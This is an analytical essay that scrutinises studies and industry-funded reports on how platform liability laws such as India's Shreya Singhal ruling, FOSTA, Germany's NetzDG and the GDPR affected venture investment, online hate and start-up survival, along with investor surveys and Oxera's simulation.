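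The ruling did not necessarily cause the remaining half. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *U.S. share of global venture capital fell more than 20%* reports that India and China gained the most as venture capital spread around the world. Average annual investment in 2015–16 was 2.3 times its 2012–14 level in India and 5.1 times in China, where no court had made a ruling like *Shreya Singhal*. Investors evidently had other reasons to put money into large Asian markets.

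A global trend cannot account for the increase in the number of Indian deals. Masnick's Indian count more than doubled, while the worldwide number fell from more than 20,000 in 2015 to about 15,000 in 2018, according to KPMG. However, the Indian count was already rising before 2015, and Crunchbase may have become better at recording small Indian deals. Comparing Indian companies that host users' content with those that do not would show whether the ruling contributed to the increase.

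### Argentina after *Belén Rodríguez*

Argentina had no statute on intermediary liability, and some plaintiffs argued that the civil code made search engines strictly liable. The model Belén Rodríguez sued Google and Yahoo because searches for her name led to pornographic sites. In late October 2014 the Supreme Court rejected strict liability and held that a search engine is not liable without notice of the unlawful material.

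Shares in MercadoLibre, the country's largest internet company, rose 21% that week, from $112.16 to $136.15, but most of the gain followed its quarterly results. Masnick cites the rise as evidence that the market "reacted very positively". The results came out after trading closed on the Thursday. TheStreet's *Mercadolibre (MELI) Stock Jumps to 11-Month High Today After Third Quarter Earnings* (2014) reported earnings of 76 cents a share, compared with the 65 analysts expected, and a share price of $134.98 on the Friday, up 17.17%. That implies a Thursday close of about $115.20, so about $21 of the week's $24 gain came after the results. The shares had risen 2.7% by Thursday's close, before subtracting any movement in the market as a whole. The ruling was also about search engines, while MercadoLibre is a marketplace that was growing fastest in Brazil.

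Venture investment in Argentina showed no clear change after the ruling. Some companies raised more money, including the online shop Avenida, which raised $30 million in 2015. But Masnick found no noticeable rise in deals by the two main local venture firms, and one of them was making fewer. He suggests that Argentina may have had too few start-ups for the law to matter, though a simpler reading is that the ruling had little effect on investment. The Argentine case does not test the theory if a rise in investment would count as support but the lack of one is explained by the country not being ready.

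He is more cautious about neighbouring Chile, which strengthened its protections in 2010. Investment rose soon afterwards, but he thinks the more likely cause is a government programme to attract entrepreneurs that began in early 2011. His analysis of India would have benefited from the same caution.

### Russia after 2012

Russia is Masnick's only example of a country that moved towards heavier liability. Investment in its internet companies grew while Dmitry Medvedev was president and trying to build a Russian Silicon Valley. Investment fell after Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012 and the government created a blacklist of sites, allowed sites to be blocked over copyright and calls to protest, and required popular bloggers to register.

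The worst of these laws arrived around 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, Western governments imposed sanctions and the price of oil fell by about half. Each of these events would have deterred foreign investment even in Russian companies that hosted no online content. Masnick acknowledges that many factors may have contributed, but he does not mention sanctions or oil. The laws were also mostly meant for state control and were backed by blocking and criminal penalties, so they are weak evidence about rules that decide who compensates a victim.

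He quotes founders who were preparing to leave. One, from the video-sharing company Coub, said in 2015 that everyone would go if they could get visas, which suggests that their worries went well beyond intermediary liability. Comparing Russian platforms with other Russian technology companies would help separate the effect of the internet laws, which applied mainly to platforms, from the effects of sanctions and cheap oil, which hit both groups.

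## Laws that gave platforms more duties

Masnick's 2019 report mostly studied legal changes that gave platforms more protection. His second report, *The Unintended Consequences of Internet Regulation* (2023), studied laws and rulings that gave them more duties, and concluded that these changes reduced investment in the companies they covered by 15.2% to 73.4%. The Copia Institute published it with the research arm of CCIA, the trade association that commissioned Lerner's cloud study. CCIA campaigns against such laws, so the report's arithmetic again needs checking.

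The lower figure in the range appears to come from the United States, where early-stage funding for social media companies fell 15.2%, from $243 million to $206 million, after a 2018 law on sex trafficking. The same kind of funding fell more, by 35%, in the EU, which was Masnick's comparison group.

Masnick does not say where the 73.4% comes from. It most likely comes from Australia, for which he gives a chart but no totals, or China, where he projected that funding for internet companies would fall below a third of its recent level. He extrapolated that projection from the first half of 2022. The Chinese government had recently fined several internet companies for antitrust violations, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores, and passed two data protection laws. If the 73.4% comes from China, it has little to do with liability for what users post.

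### FOSTA and social media funding

The 2018 law, known as FOSTA, took effect on 11 April and removed Section 230 immunity for certain civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. Masnick searched Crunchbase for funding rounds at American social media companies in the two years before and the two years after. He ran the same search for the EU and, for late-stage rounds only, China. Early-stage rounds are investments such as seed funding, and late-stage rounds are the larger ones that follow. His late-stage figures for the United States also include share sales by publicly traded companies.

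| | Two years before | Two years after | Change in rounds | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early-stage | 327 rounds, $243m | 294 rounds, $206m | −10% | −15% |
| European Union, early-stage | 111 rounds, $43m | 81 rounds, $28m | −27% | −35% |
| United States, late-stage | 202 rounds, $5.8bn | 142 rounds, $2.9bn | −30% | −50% |
| European Union, late-stage | 57 rounds, $245m | 51 rounds, $226m | −11% | −8% |
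| China, late-stage | 67 rounds, $4.5bn | 43 rounds, $4.3bn | −36% | −4% |

Masnick emphasises the dollar value of late-stage rounds, which halved in the United States and barely changed elsewhere. But the number of late-stage rounds fell more in China than in the United States, so whether the law appears to have reduced or increased deals depends on the control group. If American rounds had followed the European trend, there would have been about 181, or 39 more than there were. If they had followed the Chinese trend, there would have been about 130, or 12 fewer.

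The early-stage figures don't fit his account either. If American early-stage funding had fallen by the same percentage as European funding, it would have dropped to $158 million, $48 million less than companies actually raised. Fear of lawsuits would presumably hurt the smallest companies most. Perhaps only later investors check the legal risks carefully, or nobody sues a company until it has money, but Masnick offers no evidence for either.

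The halving of late-stage funding also depends on a few large deals. The average American round shrank from about $29 million to $20 million, and at the old average the 142 rounds in the later period would have raised $4.1 billion. A single billion-dollar round in the earlier period would account for a third of the decline. All the late-stage companies in the European control group together raised only $245 million in two years.

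FOSTA worried companies that had nothing to do with trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads, and plaintiffs sued Salesforce and Mailchimp, which sell ordinary business software, because people involved in trafficking had allegedly used it. Investors could reasonably have feared similar suits. But the law covered only one type of claim, so it would be surprising if it alone had halved investment in a whole industry.

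### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) became law in October 2017, and its penalties applied from January 2018. It covers social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. They must give users a way to report illegal posts, remove clearly illegal ones within 24 hours, and decide harder cases within a week. Fines can reach €50 million and go to the state, so NetzDG is closer to regulation than to a rule about compensating victims.

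Masnick compared funding for German social media and web hosting companies in the three years before and after the law. The total fell from more than $85 million to less than $30 million. Before the law, 21% of rounds were late-stage. Afterwards, all but one of the 33 rounds were early-stage. The exception was a private equity investment in BaxBeauty, a fashion app that Masnick could not find in either of the main app stores. He writes that there were only slightly more rounds before the law, so the 21% represents about seven or eight deals.

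The German result depends on those seven or eight deals disappearing. Such a drop would rarely happen by chance if the deals were independent, but one company often raises several rounds, so the deals may represent only four or five companies. Two or three of those companies could have failed or been acquired for reasons unrelated to the law.

Masnick's control group here is better than in most of his comparisons. He ran the same search for France and Britain, where late-stage rounds continued and increased slightly. A slump across Europe would probably have affected all three countries. However, NetzDG applies to networks with at least two million users in Germany, wherever they are based, and the first companies covered (Google, Facebook, Twitter and Change.org) were all American. Comparing the countries therefore does not separate companies that had to obey the law from those that did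 not, although German start-ups presumably expected to reach the threshold sooner than French ones.

He also thinks late-stage funding may have fallen in France after the Avia law, a French counterpart to NetzDG, took effect in July 2020. In the following year, France had two late-stage rounds and Britain had four. But the French constitutional court had already struck down the 24-hour removal rule, so the law that took effect lacked the part most likely to worry investors. If funding fell anyway, that is a reason to doubt that NetzDG caused the similar fall in Germany. Two deals are too few to tell whether funding fell, and that year was also the first full year of the pandemic.

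The fines were a smaller risk to investors than the maximum penalty suggests. According to research by Marc Liesching that Masnick cites, lawmakers expected about 500 proceedings a year over the handling of complaints, but the authorities issued no fines for this between 2018 and 2020. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) reports only one final fine by September 2021, €5 million against Facebook for an inaccurate compliance report. In the investor's calculation, the chance of an adverse judgment, q, turned out to be close to zero, although nobody could have known that in 2018, and the main lasting cost was compliance, C.

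### Australian court rulings

Masnick found that annual funding of non-financial internet start-ups in Australia rose rapidly until 2016, then fell almost as rapidly. He left out financial companies because intermediary law hardly affects them and because two very large ones, Brighte and AfterPay, distorted the totals. Australian courts had ruled for Google in defamation cases in 2013 and 2014, but he writes that from 2016 they began allowing plaintiffs to hold websites liable for what other people posted. In 2019, after the mosque shootings in Christchurch, Australia's Parliament required platforms to remove "abhorrent violent material" or face large fines.

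This comparison has no control group, and the timing fits Masnick's explanation less well than he suggests. The three rulings he cites for the change date from 2017 and 2018, after funding had started to fall. Unless investors foresaw the decisions, something else began the decline. He acknowledges that many factors may have contributed, including a broader change in Australian policy towards technology. A comparison with Australian software companies that host no public content would have been easy and would have shown whether the decline was specific to platforms.

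His example of a company harmed by Australian policy is Atlassian, which makes business software. Atlassian moved its official headquarters to Britain around 2014, when the courts were still ruling in favour of intermediaries. Its co-founder Scott Farquhar complained about the cost of regulation in a 2021 interview, but the law he singled out was the EU's data protection regulation.

### India's 2021 rules

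India reversed much of the protection that hosts had gained from *Shreya Singhal*. Rules that took effect in May 2021 required platforms to filter content and set up a complaints system, and required messaging services to make it possible to trace users. Funding for Indian social media and streaming companies rose in the first year, although Masnick had expected investment to fall.

Masnick treats India as an exception because of one company. Koo, a close copy of Twitter that had courted the ruling party, raised about $38 million, or roughly 70% of the increase. It announced the first $28 million on 26 May, the day after the rules took effect. Police had just raided Twitter's Indian offices, and the government soon declared that Twitter had lost its legal protection for failing to comply. He concludes that the rules worked as protectionism, drawing money to a local company the government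 liked.

This is a plausible explanation for Koo, but the largest deal in his data was a $43 million round for another company, Trell, and he reports no government ties for Trell. If Koo's $38 million was 70% of the increase, the increase was about $54 million. Without Koo and Trell, total investment would have fallen. That could support Masnick's argument, but it also shows that whether the law appeared to raise or lower investment depended on two deals.

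A simpler explanation is that 2021 was the peak year for venture capital worldwide. Masnick did not compare India with another country, as he had for Germany and the United States. In 2019 he attributed a rise in Indian investment to weaker liability, and in 2023 he found another rise after liability became stricter. One would expect both rises in a country where venture funding was growing anyway.

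Masnick examined individual deals only in India, where the total moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Examining deals in the other countries might have explained some of the declines there, particularly in Germany.

### Staff, lawsuits and the size of the company

The evidence on compliance costs is more persuasive than the evidence on funding. NetzDG requires companies to publish reports on how they handle complaints, including staff numbers. SoundCloud, a German audio service, had four people handling complaints in 2018 and six in 2021, along with a German lawyer and, from May 2021, seven agents at an outside contractor. Masnick estimates the requirement at six to seven staff. YouTube, which is far larger, had 77 staff handling complaints.

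SoundCloud needed its team mostly because complaints arrived unpredictably. It received none in April or May 2018, five in June and 50 in July. The company had 24 hours to remove any clearly illegal post that was reported, so it needed staff available even in months without complaints. This makes much of the cost fixed. If each employee cost $80,000 a year, six would cost about $0.5 million, which is the whole compliance budget of the hypothetical start-up with a one-in-ten chance of success. At the same pay, YouTube's 77 would cost about $6 million, which is trivial for Google.

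Masnick somewhat overstates SoundCloud's burden. He calculates that the team added more than 2% to SoundCloud's staff, but he divides by the 280 employees he found in Germany, even though two of the newer team members worked in New York. SoundCloud also received only 183 NetzDG complaints in 2021, or about one per team member every twelve days. The team must have spent most of its time on other work, such as enforcing SoundCloud's own rules, which it would have had to do even without the law.

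NetzDG's two-million-user threshold matters as much as its fixed cost. A start-up below the threshold pays nothing and a very large company hardly notices the expense, but a company that has just crossed it has to hire a team. One would therefore expect the law to deter investment in companies that are about to become large. Masnick's finding fits this, since German late-stage funding disappeared while early-stage funding continued. That fit is the best reason to take his German result seriously despite the small number of deals.

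Lawsuits have a similar fixed cost, which can bankrupt a platform even when a safe harbour protects it. Masnick's example is Veoh, a video site that launched at about the same time as YouTube with nearly ten times the funding. Universal Music sued it in 2007 over infringing uploads. Veoh relied on the American copyright safe harbour and won every major ruling, but its founder announced in 2010, halfway through the case, that it was bankrupt, largely because of legal fees.

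CCIA (2023) estimated that in 2022 NetzDG led four large sites to remove 5,138 posts that they would not otherwise have removed, at a cost to the German economy of €20.4 million, or more than $4,300 a post. It counted a removal as an effect of the law only if the post did not also break the site's own rules. But Masnick argues that companies remove posts under their own rules to avoid the risk of a NetzDG fine. If he is right, the law caused many more removals than CCIA counted, including some of lawful posts, and the cost per post was much lower.

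### Did NetzDG reduce hate?

Masnick writes that there are few signs NetzDG reduced online hate, and he calls the statistical studies inconclusive. The studies he cites date from 2018 and 2019. Economists who studied the law later had more data and found effects.

Andres and Slivko compared Twitter users in Germany with users elsewhere, mainly in Austria, where the law did not apply. They drew random samples of people who followed the far-right AfD in Germany or FPÖ in Austria, and kept 1,337 users whose location they could establish. Google software scored each tweet for insults, threats and other abuse. After the law, German users posted about 10% fewer hateful tweets on migration-related topics than expected from the comparison with users elsewhere, or roughly one fewer insulting tweet per user every two months. Their tweets on other subjects did not change.

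In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) compared groups of users within Germany. They collected 811,332 tweets containing the German word for refugee and compared users who had posted the most toxic quarter of content before the law with everyone else. The first group's tweets became 19% less toxic, relative to the average. Some of that fall is probably a statistical artefact, because people selected for their most toxic period tend to post less toxic content afterwards even if nothing changes. The fall was about 5% when the researchers selected AfD followers instead, which largely avoids this problem.

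Jiménez Durán and colleagues then looked at 10,080 attacks on refugees recorded between 2016 and 2020, most of them damage to refugee homes. Attacks fell most in towns where many people followed the AfD on Facebook, as would be expected if online hate encourages violence, but the effect was small. A town one standard deviation above the average in AfD followers had 1% fewer attacks after the law than it would have had otherwise. The effect was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals, and surveys showed no improvement in attitudes to refugees. The researchers conclude that the law made attacks harder to organise but did not change attitudes.

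The main rival explanation is that the refugee crisis was fading by 2018. This is less likely because towns with many AfD followers and towns with few had followed similar trends before the law, though the crisis could have faded faster in some towns than in others. In a separate test, the researchers combined data from 21 other countries to build a comparison whose hate crime rate matched Germany's before NetzDG. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than the comparison. This estimate depends on a single country, so any other change in Germany in late 2017 could have contributed to the difference.

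If both the 250 crimes and CCIA's €20.4 million are about right, the law cost around €82,000 for each violent hate crime it prevented. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the benefit of a less abusive internet and the loss of lawful posts that platforms may have deleted, which, as Masnick rightly says, nobody has measured properly. A legislator might well find that cost acceptable, and would certainly want to know about the crimes prevented as well as the effect on venture capital.

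NetzDG does not seem to have driven users away from the large platforms either. Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared visits to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube with visits to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, in Germany and 35 other rich countries. The number of people using the regulated platforms in Germany rose by about 8% relative to the others. The traffic data are estimates from samples of browsers and cover only seven sites. But if moderation attracts users, a duty to moderate could help established platforms while discouraging investment in their smaller competitors. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend clear and narrow rules, partly to limit compliance costs.

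### Did FOSTA reduce trafficking?

FOSTA has achieved much less relative to its drawbacks. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, found that federal prosecutors had used the law's criminal provision only once in three years. Prosecutors said the law was new and older laws had served them well. According to a passage of the report quoted in Above the Law's *As Everyone Rushes to Change Section 230* (2021), nobody had won civil damages under FOSTA's main provision, and prosecutors had not sought restitution for victims.

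The law's other effects are hard to separate from those of the federal seizure of Backpage, the largest site for buying and selling commercial sex, on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA took effect. GAO reports that the two events together disrupted the market. Many sites moved abroad, and the FBI found it much harder to identify victims and traffickers because Backpage had generally answered its requests for information. Masnick counts this against FOSTA, but the authorities closed Backpage without using the law. Fear of FOSTA may still have added to the FBI's difficulty by pushing other sites overseas.

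A later study compared arrests and violent crime before and after FOSTA. It estimated that sex trafficking cases fell by 2.5% and arrests for prostitution rose by 5.7%, according to *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. Neither change was statistically significant. Arrests are also an ambiguous measure, because they fall both when there is less trafficking and when the police are worse at finding it.

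Masnick and other critics say that the law endangered sex workers, who had used online ads to screen clients and avoid working on the street. Masnick's evidence on deaths concerns Craigslist, which opened its erotic services section in different American cities at different times between 2002 and 2010, so researchers could compare cities that had the section with cities that did not yet have it. Masnick gives their result as a 10% to 17% reduction in the number of women killed. A 2017 presentation of *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2017) gave a range of 1% to 17%, which includes almost no effect. *Negotiated Safety?* found a similar association between Backpage and lower homicide rates.

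The study on Goldman's blog found no significant change in the number of women killed or raped after FOSTA, although more deaths would be expected if the opening of sex-work advertising sites had saved lives. Advertisers may have moved to foreign sites quickly enough to avoid the worst effects. Homicide is also rare, and homicide data would not show lost income or greater difficulty in refusing clients. Harm to sex workers is plausible, but the homicide data do not establish it.

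Given these results, FOSTA would be hard to justify if it caused even a small loss of investment. NetzDG is harder to judge because it probably achieved some of what legislators wanted.

### The GDPR and American investors

Economists have measured more carefully how one other European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected venture investment. The GDPR governs how companies collect and use personal data. It does not determine whether platforms are liable for what their users post, but it is relevant here because it imposed new duties and legal uncertainty on start-ups on a known date, in only one of the two regions that researchers often compare.

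Masnick blurs this distinction. In his review of earlier research, he says an early version of a GDPR study linked "increased intermediary liability" to lower investment. He treats a 2017 paper by Anja Lambrecht similarly. That paper found that venture funding for European internet start-ups slowed relative to the United States after the EU's e-Privacy Directive of 2002. Both studies provide evidence about privacy rules. The e-Privacy comparison also covers the aftermath of the dot-com crash, when much else differed between the two regions.

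In a study whose final version appeared in 2021, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European start-ups with American ones before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They found significant declines in the number of European deals, the size of each deal and the total invested. The comparison left open whether investors had become more cautious or European start-ups had become less attractive for some unrelated reason.

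*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addressed that problem by also comparing investors. It combined VentureXpert and Crunchbase data from 2014 to 2019 and separated European deals led by Americans from those led by Europeans. American investors are further away and have more trouble judging whether a start-up complies with a European law, so new legal uncertainty should deter them more.

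| Deals in EU start-ups, relative to US start-ups | Change in monthly number of deals | Change in amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| Led by American investors | −20.6% | −13.2% |
| Led by EU investors | −13.0% (not significant) | −4.5% (not significant) |

The pattern fits the theory. If European start-ups had simply become worse, American and European investors should have pulled back about equally. The declines were also larger for new companies and for those whose business depends on data, which were most exposed to the regulation. The probability that American and European investors would share a deal rose by about 37%, mainly because the Americans who stayed joined rounds led by Europeans. One would expect this from investors worried about an unfamiliar law, since a local partner can check the legal position more cheaply.

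Masnick's comparisons for Germany and the United States have none of these features. He used one total for the years before each law and one for the years after, so he could not see whether a decline had already begun. He also did not test whether the companies most exposed to the law suffered most. Jia and colleagues had monthly data for more than four years before the GDPR took effect, and they studied start-ups in every industry, so a handful of deals could not determine the result.

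The estimate could still be biased in either direction. An American fund that stops investing in European start-ups may put the money into American ones, in which case the estimate overstates the total loss of investment. But American start-ups with European customers must also comply with the GDPR, which leads the estimate to understate the loss. Two of the researchers received support from an organisation called Data Catalyst.

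The GDPR affects nearly every company that handles personal data, and Jia and colleagues estimate that it reduced American-led investment in Europe by about 13%. Masnick's figures would mean that FOSTA, which concerns a single category of crime, cut late-stage investment in American social media by nearly half relative to Europe. It is hard to see why investors would react so much more strongly to the narrower law.

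The GDPR also took effect six weeks after FOSTA, so it probably depressed funding in the European group that Masnick used as a control. Correcting for this would strengthen his late-stage finding, because European funding would have held up even better without the GDPR. The GDPR might also explain why early-stage funding fell further in Europe than in the United States.

These data end in December 2019, nineteen months after the GDPR took effect, so we can't tell from them whether its impact lasted. Some of the early caution came from uncertainty about what counted as compliance, since even the large platforms that start-ups depend on announced their plans only around the deadline. That uncertainty should have faded as courts and regulators clarified the rules, but the cost of complying would have remained. A follow-up study would have to separate both effects from those of the pandemic and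 the worldwide boom and bust in venture capital that followed.

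## Investor surveys and simulations of start-ups

Some researchers ask investors what they would do under a different law, or simulate a start-up under different laws. Both methods can test rules that no country has adopted. They also avoid having to separate a law's effect from everything else that happened at the time, as Lerner and Masnick had to try to do after a real ruling or law. But nobody risks any money in the surveys or simulations, so the results depend heavily on the questions and assumptions.

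### How Oxera's model works

Oxera's 2015 study for Google simulates start-ups in Chile, Germany, India and Thailand, four countries that Oxera and Google chose together. Each start-up begins with its founder's money, set at one and a half years of an IT worker's salary. It also has a small chance of receiving venture capital, from 1.5% in Thailand to 8% in Germany. The model randomly draws its revenue per user and its user growth rate, which has a median of 28.4% a quarter. Every quarter the start-up collects revenue, raises a little money for each new user, and pays for staff, marketing, technology and compliance. It fails if it runs out of cash and does not recover within nine months, and it counts as a success if it lasts five years.

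Oxera runs the model 100,000 times under a country's existing law and compares the results with those under an ideal safe harbour, where the conditions are clear and cheap to meet, and meeting them removes all legal risk.

Lawsuits play little part in the results. In Chile, Germany and India, Oxera found too few cases against start-ups to estimate the risk, so it set the risk to zero under both laws. The whole effect there comes from cheaper compliance. Based on interviewees' estimates, Oxera assumed that the ideal law would cut the cost of monitoring content and handling complaints by 60% in Chile, 70% in India, 74% in Germany and 80% in Thailand.

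The second column below expresses those savings as a share of the average revenue per user that Oxera assumed.

| | Assumed saving, as share of revenue | Success rate, existing law | Success rate, ideal law | Relative rise | Extra survivors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 2.7% | 11.3% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 4 |
| Germany | 7.8% | 18.0% | 19.6% | 8.7% | 16 |
| India | 14.7% | 7.6% | 9.2% | 21.5% | 16 |
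| Thailand | 14.9% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 15 |

The simulation mostly converts an estimate of compliance costs into a survival rate, so assuming a larger saving produces a larger rise in survival. The reliability of its results therefore depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

Oxera has some evidence that compliance is expensive. Mouthshut, an Indian review site, employed five people to deal with just over 100 notices a month. The Thai portal MThai had more than 20 people checking posts before publication and blocked uploads at night to save money. But these examples do not show how much of this work a better law would eliminate, since most sites would still want to remove spam and abuse.

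Analysys Mason's *The impact of a content-filtering mandate on online service providers* (2018), sponsored by Google and the lobby group Allied 4 Startups, estimates that mandatory filtering would cost a medium-sized start-up as much as 4% of its revenue. This is lower than Oxera's earlier estimates of compliance costs for most of these countries, but it covers only one duty. Based on the table, a cost of that size would change the success rate by about 5% in relative terms, or less than one percentage point in Germany.

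### What a 24% rise means

According to Oxera's summary, success rates could rise by between 4% in Chile and 24% in Thailand. These increases are relative to low existing rates. Of 1,000 Thai start-ups in the model, 65 survive under the existing law and 80 under the ideal one. Germany's 8.7% rise saves about as many companies per thousand as Thailand's 24%, because more German start-ups survive under existing law.

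Fifteen more survivors in a thousand companies could still matter to investors. Raising the hypothetical start-up's one-in-ten chance of a $100 million payoff by 1.5 percentage points would add $1.5 million to its expected payoff. That probably overstates the gain, because Oxera notes that some of the extra Thai survivors would be only marginally successful.

### Which assumptions matter

Oxera varied four assumptions, one at a time. Changing the founders' patience or the economies of scale made little difference, and the Thai rise stayed between 20% and 28%. When compliance costs were 20% lower or higher, the rise ranged from 18% to 30%.

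The largest change came from a test with "active investors", who cut funding by 25% over a year for a company that is sued, but put in extra money if it is expected to break even within a year. The rise in Thai survival fell from 24% to 8.3%, or from about 15 extra survivors per thousand to 6. The other countries' results barely moved. Thailand is the only country where the model allows lawsuits, so these investors were probably rescuing companies that a legal bill had left short of cash. Real investors often support a company that is close to breaking even, so 8.3% may be the better estimate, but Oxera's summary gives only the 24%.

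Oxera did not test its revenue assumptions, although they are among the roughest in the model. It halved every revenue figure it found, on the reasonable ground that companies that publish their figures tend to be more successful than average. If its compliance costs are right, halving revenue doubled them as a share of revenue. With the original revenue figures, the Thai saving would have been about 7.5% of revenue instead of 15%.

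Other assumptions lead the model to underestimate the effect. In the Thai model, a lawsuit costs a company 30,000 baht, plus a fine of 60,000 baht if it loses, for a total of about $2,800. In reality, Thai courts have closed services, and one gave a webmaster of the news site Prachatai an eight-month prison sentence for deleting an illegal comment too slowly. The model also leaves out people who never start a company because of the law.

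In a separate run, Oxera modelled a generic country that moves from full liability, with no safe harbour, to the ideal law. Start-up success rates rose by about 70%. This suggests that liability could matter a great deal where lawsuits are common, but Oxera does not say how common or expensive it assumed they would be.

### Do investors think about liability?

According to Oxera's interviews, investors and many founders rarely considered intermediary liability explicitly. When founders did see a risk, they tended to drop the feature that caused it.

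This finding deserves some weight because it does not help Google's case. It is also consistent with Oxera's main model, in which investors do not react to lawsuits. But the evidence behind it is thin. Of the 19 interviewees Oxera lists, only one is described as a venture capital investor, and seven worked for Google.

Liability law could still affect companies whose investors ignore it, since a company may be sued unexpectedly or a founder may drop a feature to avoid liability. But if investors rarely think about liability, they may form their opinions about it only while answering a questionnaire.

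### Booz and Company's survey of angel investors

Investors expressed strong views on liability when the consultancy Booz and Company asked them about it in 2011. For *The Impact of U.S. Internet Copyright Regulations on Early-Stage Investment*, Le Merle, Sarma and colleagues surveyed 189 American angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, and interviewed 24 venture capitalists. Google paid for the study. The researchers recruited the angels mainly through Keiretsu Forum, an investors' network of which Le Merle had been president.

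Survey respondents rated their interest in a hypothetical distributor of digital content from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted 5 or more as interested. Under existing law, 27% were interested, but only 5% would be if websites became liable for unlicensed material uploaded by users. The report correctly describes this as an 81% reduction in the pool of interested investors, but it amounts to 22% of all respondents. Another 47% were not interested even under existing law.

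The widely quoted figure of 68% is for Europe. Oxera takes it from a companion study, *The Impact of EU Internet Copyright Regulations on Early-Stage Investment* (Ahmed, Le Merle and colleagues, 2012), whose European sample had only 54 investors. If 27% of them were interested to begin with, as in the United States, that would be about 15 people, and the 68% would represent ten of them changing their minds.

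The American respondents reacted just as strongly to favourable changes. The share who were interested rose from 27% to 57% if websites could resolve legal disputes quickly, to 58% if the law limited penalties for sites acting in good faith, and to 50% if licences became cheaper and simpler. Respondents probably gave great weight to whatever the question had just mentioned, since faster dispute resolution alone seems unlikely to double the number of people willing to fund such companies.

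Le Merle and colleagues had respondents choose between investments in the same company under different laws, economic conditions, levels of competition and expected returns. Seventy-four percent preferred investing under the existing law, with a weak economy and several competitors, to investing under a law that held websites liable, with a strong economy and no competitors. The researchers calculated that the legal environment accounted for 47% of the decision.

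This method is better than asking about the law by itself, but the 47% is the law's share among only four factors, in a survey that held the management team, business and finances constant. The share also depends on the options offered, because a choice between existing law and full liability for uploads gives the law more weight than a choice between two similar safe harbours would.

The investors also said they would need an additional return of 20 times their money to accept website liability. The researchers put the usual average return at about 3 times, so an angel investor who normally expected $300,000 from a $100,000 investment would want $2.3 million. The European investors wanted an additional 8 times their money, according to Oxera.

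### Fifth Era's survey in eight countries

Le Merle later repeated the exercise at his own firm, Fifth Era. Le Merle, Le Merle and Engstrom (2014), in *The Impact of Internet Regulation on Early Stage Investment*, surveyed 330 investors in Australia, France, Germany, India, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. The samples included 70 Americans, 60 Britons, 30 Spaniards and 30 Australians, so one person's answer changes the Spanish or Australian result by more than three percentage points.

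Many of the respondents may never have funded a start-up, because those in the United States, Britain and Australia, nearly half the sample, could qualify on income or net worth alone. In Britain, an income of £100,000 a year was enough. Respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain needed experience of early-stage investment.

Respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, with no neutral option.

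| Statement, in summary | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| An ambiguous regulatory framework makes me uncomfortable investing in sites with user-uploaded music or video | 88% |
| Uncertain and often large damages make me uncomfortable investing in content intermediaries | 85% |
| More anti-piracy regulation of upload sites would deter me from investing in those with music or video | 78% |

All three statements present the law as a deterrent, and almost any investor would probably be uncomfortable with large and uncertain damages. The answers about ambiguity also do not show a preference for weaker liability, because a strict rule can be clearer than a vague safe harbour.

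The survey asked how the legal environment affected respondents' investing, and 93% of Americans said the effect was negative, compared with 80% of Germans and 78% of Indians. If these answers reflected the actual rules, Indians would have been more worried than Germans, since Oxera considered India's law much more burdensome, and Americans would have been among the least worried, because they had Section 230 and a safe harbour for copyright.

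Investors also tended to prefer the law they knew. In the 2011 survey, 89% of Americans said they would rather invest under American than European copyright law, and Le Merle and colleagues suggested that Europe might show how stricter rules would affect investment. But in 2014, 80% of British investors and 57% of Spanish ones preferred European to American law, and 73% of Australians preferred their own. Familiarity seems to explain these answers better than strictness. It would also help explain why, after the GDPR, American investors pulled back from Europe more than European investors did.

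Advocates used both surveys in lobbying. Protect Innovation's *The Economics of SOPA and PROTECT IP*, a collection of documents opposing two American anti-piracy bills, included the Booz study. The policy director of Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, co-wrote the 2014 report, and the group announced that it would use the findings to push Congress for copyright reform.

### Stated and actual behaviour

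A survey can show whether investors expect a law to help or hurt them and what they dislike about it. Surveys are much less reliable for estimating the size of the effect, because investors lose nothing by exaggerating. Some respondents may also hope to influence the law because they own shares in companies that would benefit.

One of the answers from 2011 can be roughly compared with actual behaviour. The angels said they would need an additional return of 5 times their money to invest in a weak economy, which would raise the usual 3 times to 8. According to the 2014 report, annual investment by American angels fell by about a third during the financial crisis, from $26.0 billion in 2007 to $17.6 billion in 2009. One would expect a much bigger decline if angels had started to demand 8 times their money. If they overstated their reaction to a recession, they probably overstated their reaction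 to website liability as well.

People can misjudge their own reactions even when they have no reason to exaggerate. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The NTIA and Section 230* describes an experiment in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook. After they had gone a month without it, the average amount fell by 14%. Investors might likewise mind a new liability rule less than they expected.

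Investors raise a wider range of concerns in more open conversations. *EU Policies on Online Entrepreneurship*, a study by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, reports that American venture capitalists disagreed about how much policy mattered to investment in online companies. Most criticised European labour law, because they did not want their money tied up in a workforce that a young company might need to change. Neither the Booz survey nor the Fifth Era survey reports an answer about labour law.

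Investors in those conversations found Europe's online regulation hard to navigate, and ECIPE concluded that they might reject European proposals because they could not tell exactly what the risks were. This supports the surveys' finding that uncertainty puts investors off, but not the claim that liability matters more than the economy, the competition and the expected return.

A more convincing survey would ask investors why they turned down particular deals, without mentioning the law first. Researchers could also compare investors' answers with the investments they make after a legal change.

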